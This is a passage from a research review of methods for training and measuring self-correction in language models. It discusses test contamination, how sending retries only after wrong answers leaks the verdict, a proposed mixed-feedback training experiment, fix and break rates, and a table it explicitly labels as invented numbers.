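A possibly worse problem is that the models may have trained on solutions to test puzzles. By Yao's description, the 800 failed attempts came from the same 500 puzzles later used as the test. The condition with the most successes would have supplied the most solutions, and memorising them could account for much of the gain. Fresh tries also had nearly the same prompt as the test, whereas a repair may refer to an earlier attempt that is missing from the test prompt.

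A fairer comparison would train on equal numbers of successes, of similar length, and test on new puzzles. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) shows one way to do this for two sources of corrections. The base model had recovered from only 76 of 100 errors, so the researchers repeated those recoveries until both training sets had 1,536 examples. They also matched the lengths pair by pair. Repetition equalises the amount of training but not the variety of examples. With Yao's data, drawing 20 successes from each condition would equalise both, though 20 is very few.

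Different training methods can produce different results from the same successes. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on problems it had solved with feedback, then tested it on unseen problems without feedback. Its accuracy was 59.4% before training, 58.2% after imitating rewritten versions of the successful answers and 64.7% after self-distillation. A model that doesn't improve through imitation might therefore still learn from the same feedback through another method.

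İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, used shuffled feedback in training itself. A small code model solved 8 test tasks without training, 8 after training on real errors, and 10 after training on errors matched with the wrong tasks. The numbers are too small to rank the methods, but a model trained on shuffled feedback is a useful control for any claim that the feedback's content mattered.

### How a retry can leak a verdict

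If a model is asked to retry only after wrong answers, the request tells it that its answer was wrong. Ending the dialogue at the first right answer has the same effect, so experiments with either rule do not measure intrinsic self-correction. Such rules are common. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model reflects and tries again only after a checker finds a failure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), runs with feedback end as soon as a submission is fully correct. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a fixed negative message after wrong answers, even in its version of SCoRe, although Kumar and colleagues had sent the same request after right and wrong answers.

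In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) avoided the leak by sending each message whether the answer was right or wrong. Their 8-billion-parameter model predicted the products of chemical reactions and got 41.6% right at first. The last column below applies the measured fix rates to a retry sent only after wrong answers.

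| Second turn | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Accuracy, sent after every answer (%) | Accuracy, sent only after wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh try | 17.4 | 25.1 | 41.3 | 51.8 |
| Neutral request to review | 1.8 | 3.6 | 41.1 | 42.7 |
| "There may be an issue" | 3.9 | 11.7 | 39.0 | 43.9 |
| Told the answer is wrong | 6.4 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 45.3 |

Telling the model that it was wrong lowered its accuracy by almost 10 points. If the experimenters had sent that message only after wrong answers, the same behaviour would have looked like a gain of nearly 4 points.

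Fresh tries fixed the most errors but broke about as many right answers, and on average this has to be so. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that it fails and then succeeds is

(1 − *p*)*p*,

which is also the chance that it succeeds and then fails. Fresh tries after every answer therefore leave average accuracy unchanged, while fresh tries only after wrong answers raise it by 10 points here. A model that raises its accuracy by revising every answer is doing something that a fresh try can't, provided both prompts contain the same instructions.

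Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured the value of external feedback by telling five models whether each of their answers to four-option questions was right. GPT-4o reached 86.5% accuracy with this feedback and 79.1% when it reviewed its answers without it. When told an answer was wrong, GPT-4o corrected 33.4% of its errors, about the same as random guessing among the other three options. Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 16.8%, but the feedback still raised its accuracy, largely because the model kept 99.9% of its right answers.

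To avoid revealing to the model whether its answer was correct, an experimenter has to send the same request after every answer, fix the number of turns in advance, and score the last answer even if an earlier one was correct.

### A direct test of mixed training

A direct test would train five copies of one model, each with feedback withheld from a different share of revision requests: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. In every training dialogue, the model would answer a problem, be asked to revise whether or not the answer was right, and answer again. The request would always have the same wording. Unless feedback was being withheld, it would also include feedback on the answer, such as test results, which would sometimes be positive.

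All five copies should train on the same problems with the same reward, and an answer checker should score each attempt. The training program should include or omit feedback at random for each problem, so that all attempts in a GRPO group get the same treatment. This avoids the instability that Yuan and colleagues found.

The compute count has to include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, because feedback lengthens the context. Matching the number of updates instead would favour the copies that get more feedback. At equal compute, the copies may still differ in how many successful corrections they learn from. The main comparison should allow this, since producing more successes is one way feedback could help. A second comparison with equal numbers of successes would show whether the content of the corrections also matters. Training another copy at a withholding rate of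 50%, but with shuffled feedback, would test whether the benefit requires accurate feedback.

After training, each copy would revise its answers to unseen problems under four conditions.

| Condition in the test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Real feedback | How well the model corrects with help |
| Shuffled feedback | How much the benefit depends on the content of the feedback |
| No feedback | Intrinsic self-correction |
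| Fresh try | What a second attempt achieves without the first answer |

Shuffling feedback only among wrong answers, as in Yao's study, keeps the verdict correct and makes only the details false. Shuffling it across all answers makes the verdict unreliable too. Testing both would separate the effect of the verdict from that of the details, which Gehring and colleagues' test with unrelated feedback could not do.

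The decisive comparison is between a model trained with feedback withheld on some turns and one trained with it withheld on all turns, both tested without feedback. If feedback is withheld on 50% of turns, the first model gets only about half as much practice without feedback as the second. If it still corrects itself better, the turns with feedback must have taught it something that lasts without them. Beating a model that always had feedback in training would show much less, because that model never practised without feedback, and practice alone could explain the difference.

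If mixed training improves correction with real feedback but not without it, the model has probably learned two separate habits. The researchers should choose one mixed rate in advance or on separate problems, because the best of three could beat 100% withholding on the final test by luck.

### Measuring correction separately from problem-solving

Researchers should report first-attempt accuracy and the fix and break rates as well as accuracy after revision. *S²R* (2025) calculates both rates by comparing the first answer with the last, however many attempts come between. Using this comparison with a fixed number of turns prevents experimenters from choosing the best attempt afterwards.

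Fix rates on models' own errors are still not directly comparable, because the errors left after better first answers are probably harder. So each copy should also revise the same set of answers, for example 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right ones that the starting model wrote for unseen problems. Silver and colleagues similarly gave several models the same altered openings from another model. The answers should appear as the model's own earlier turn, because Tsui found that models correct errors in a user's message much more readily than errors in their own.

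Testing models on the common set of errors can't replace testing them on their own answers. Kumar and colleagues found that a model can get better at correcting a fixed set of errors while getting worse at correcting the new errors it makes. A stronger solver may also do better on the common set by solving the problems again, so the test needs fresh attempts at those problems for comparison.

With 1,000 wrong answers, a difference between fix rates of 20% and 25% would be about 2.7 times its standard error, not counting random variation between training runs. Training each copy at least three times would show how large that variation is. Aneesh and colleagues trained each model once and acknowledge that their significance tests don't account for it.

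Someone deciding whether to use such a model would also want to know whether another use of the same computation would work better. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares revision with voting among independent answers when both use the same number of tokens. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that voting did better than repeated re-answering on the 2025 AIME problems.

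### An invented result

This table uses invented numbers to show how mixed training could raise accuracy after revision without improving correction. Each model answers 1,000 unseen problems, revises every answer without feedback, and then revises the common set.

| Invented results (%) | 100% withholding | 50% withholding |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Fix rate on its own wrong answers | 20.0 | 16.0 |
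| Break rate on its own right answers | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Accuracy after revision | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| Fix rate on the common wrong answers | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Break rate on the common right answers | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fresh tries on the problems behind the common wrong answers | 22.0 | 34.0 |

The model trained at 100% withholding starts with 600 right answers, fixes 80 of its 400 errors and breaks 30 right answers, so it ends with 650. The mixed model starts with 700, fixes 48 of its 300 errors and breaks 35 right answers, so it ends with 713. The mixed model's final accuracy is 6.3 points higher, but revision added only 1.3 points to its accuracy, compared with 5.0 for the model trained at 100% withholding.

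The fix rate drops from 20% to 16% after mixed training, but this may be because the model's remaining errors are harder. When both models are given the same wrong answers, each fixes 20%. The mixed model solves more of those problems from scratch, 34% compared with 22% for the other model, so mixed training seems to have improved its problem solving without improving its self-correction.

If the mixed model instead corrected 40% of the common wrong answers and still changed only 5% of the right ones to wrong, better problem-solving would be an unlikely explanation, because its fresh tries succeed only 34% of the time.
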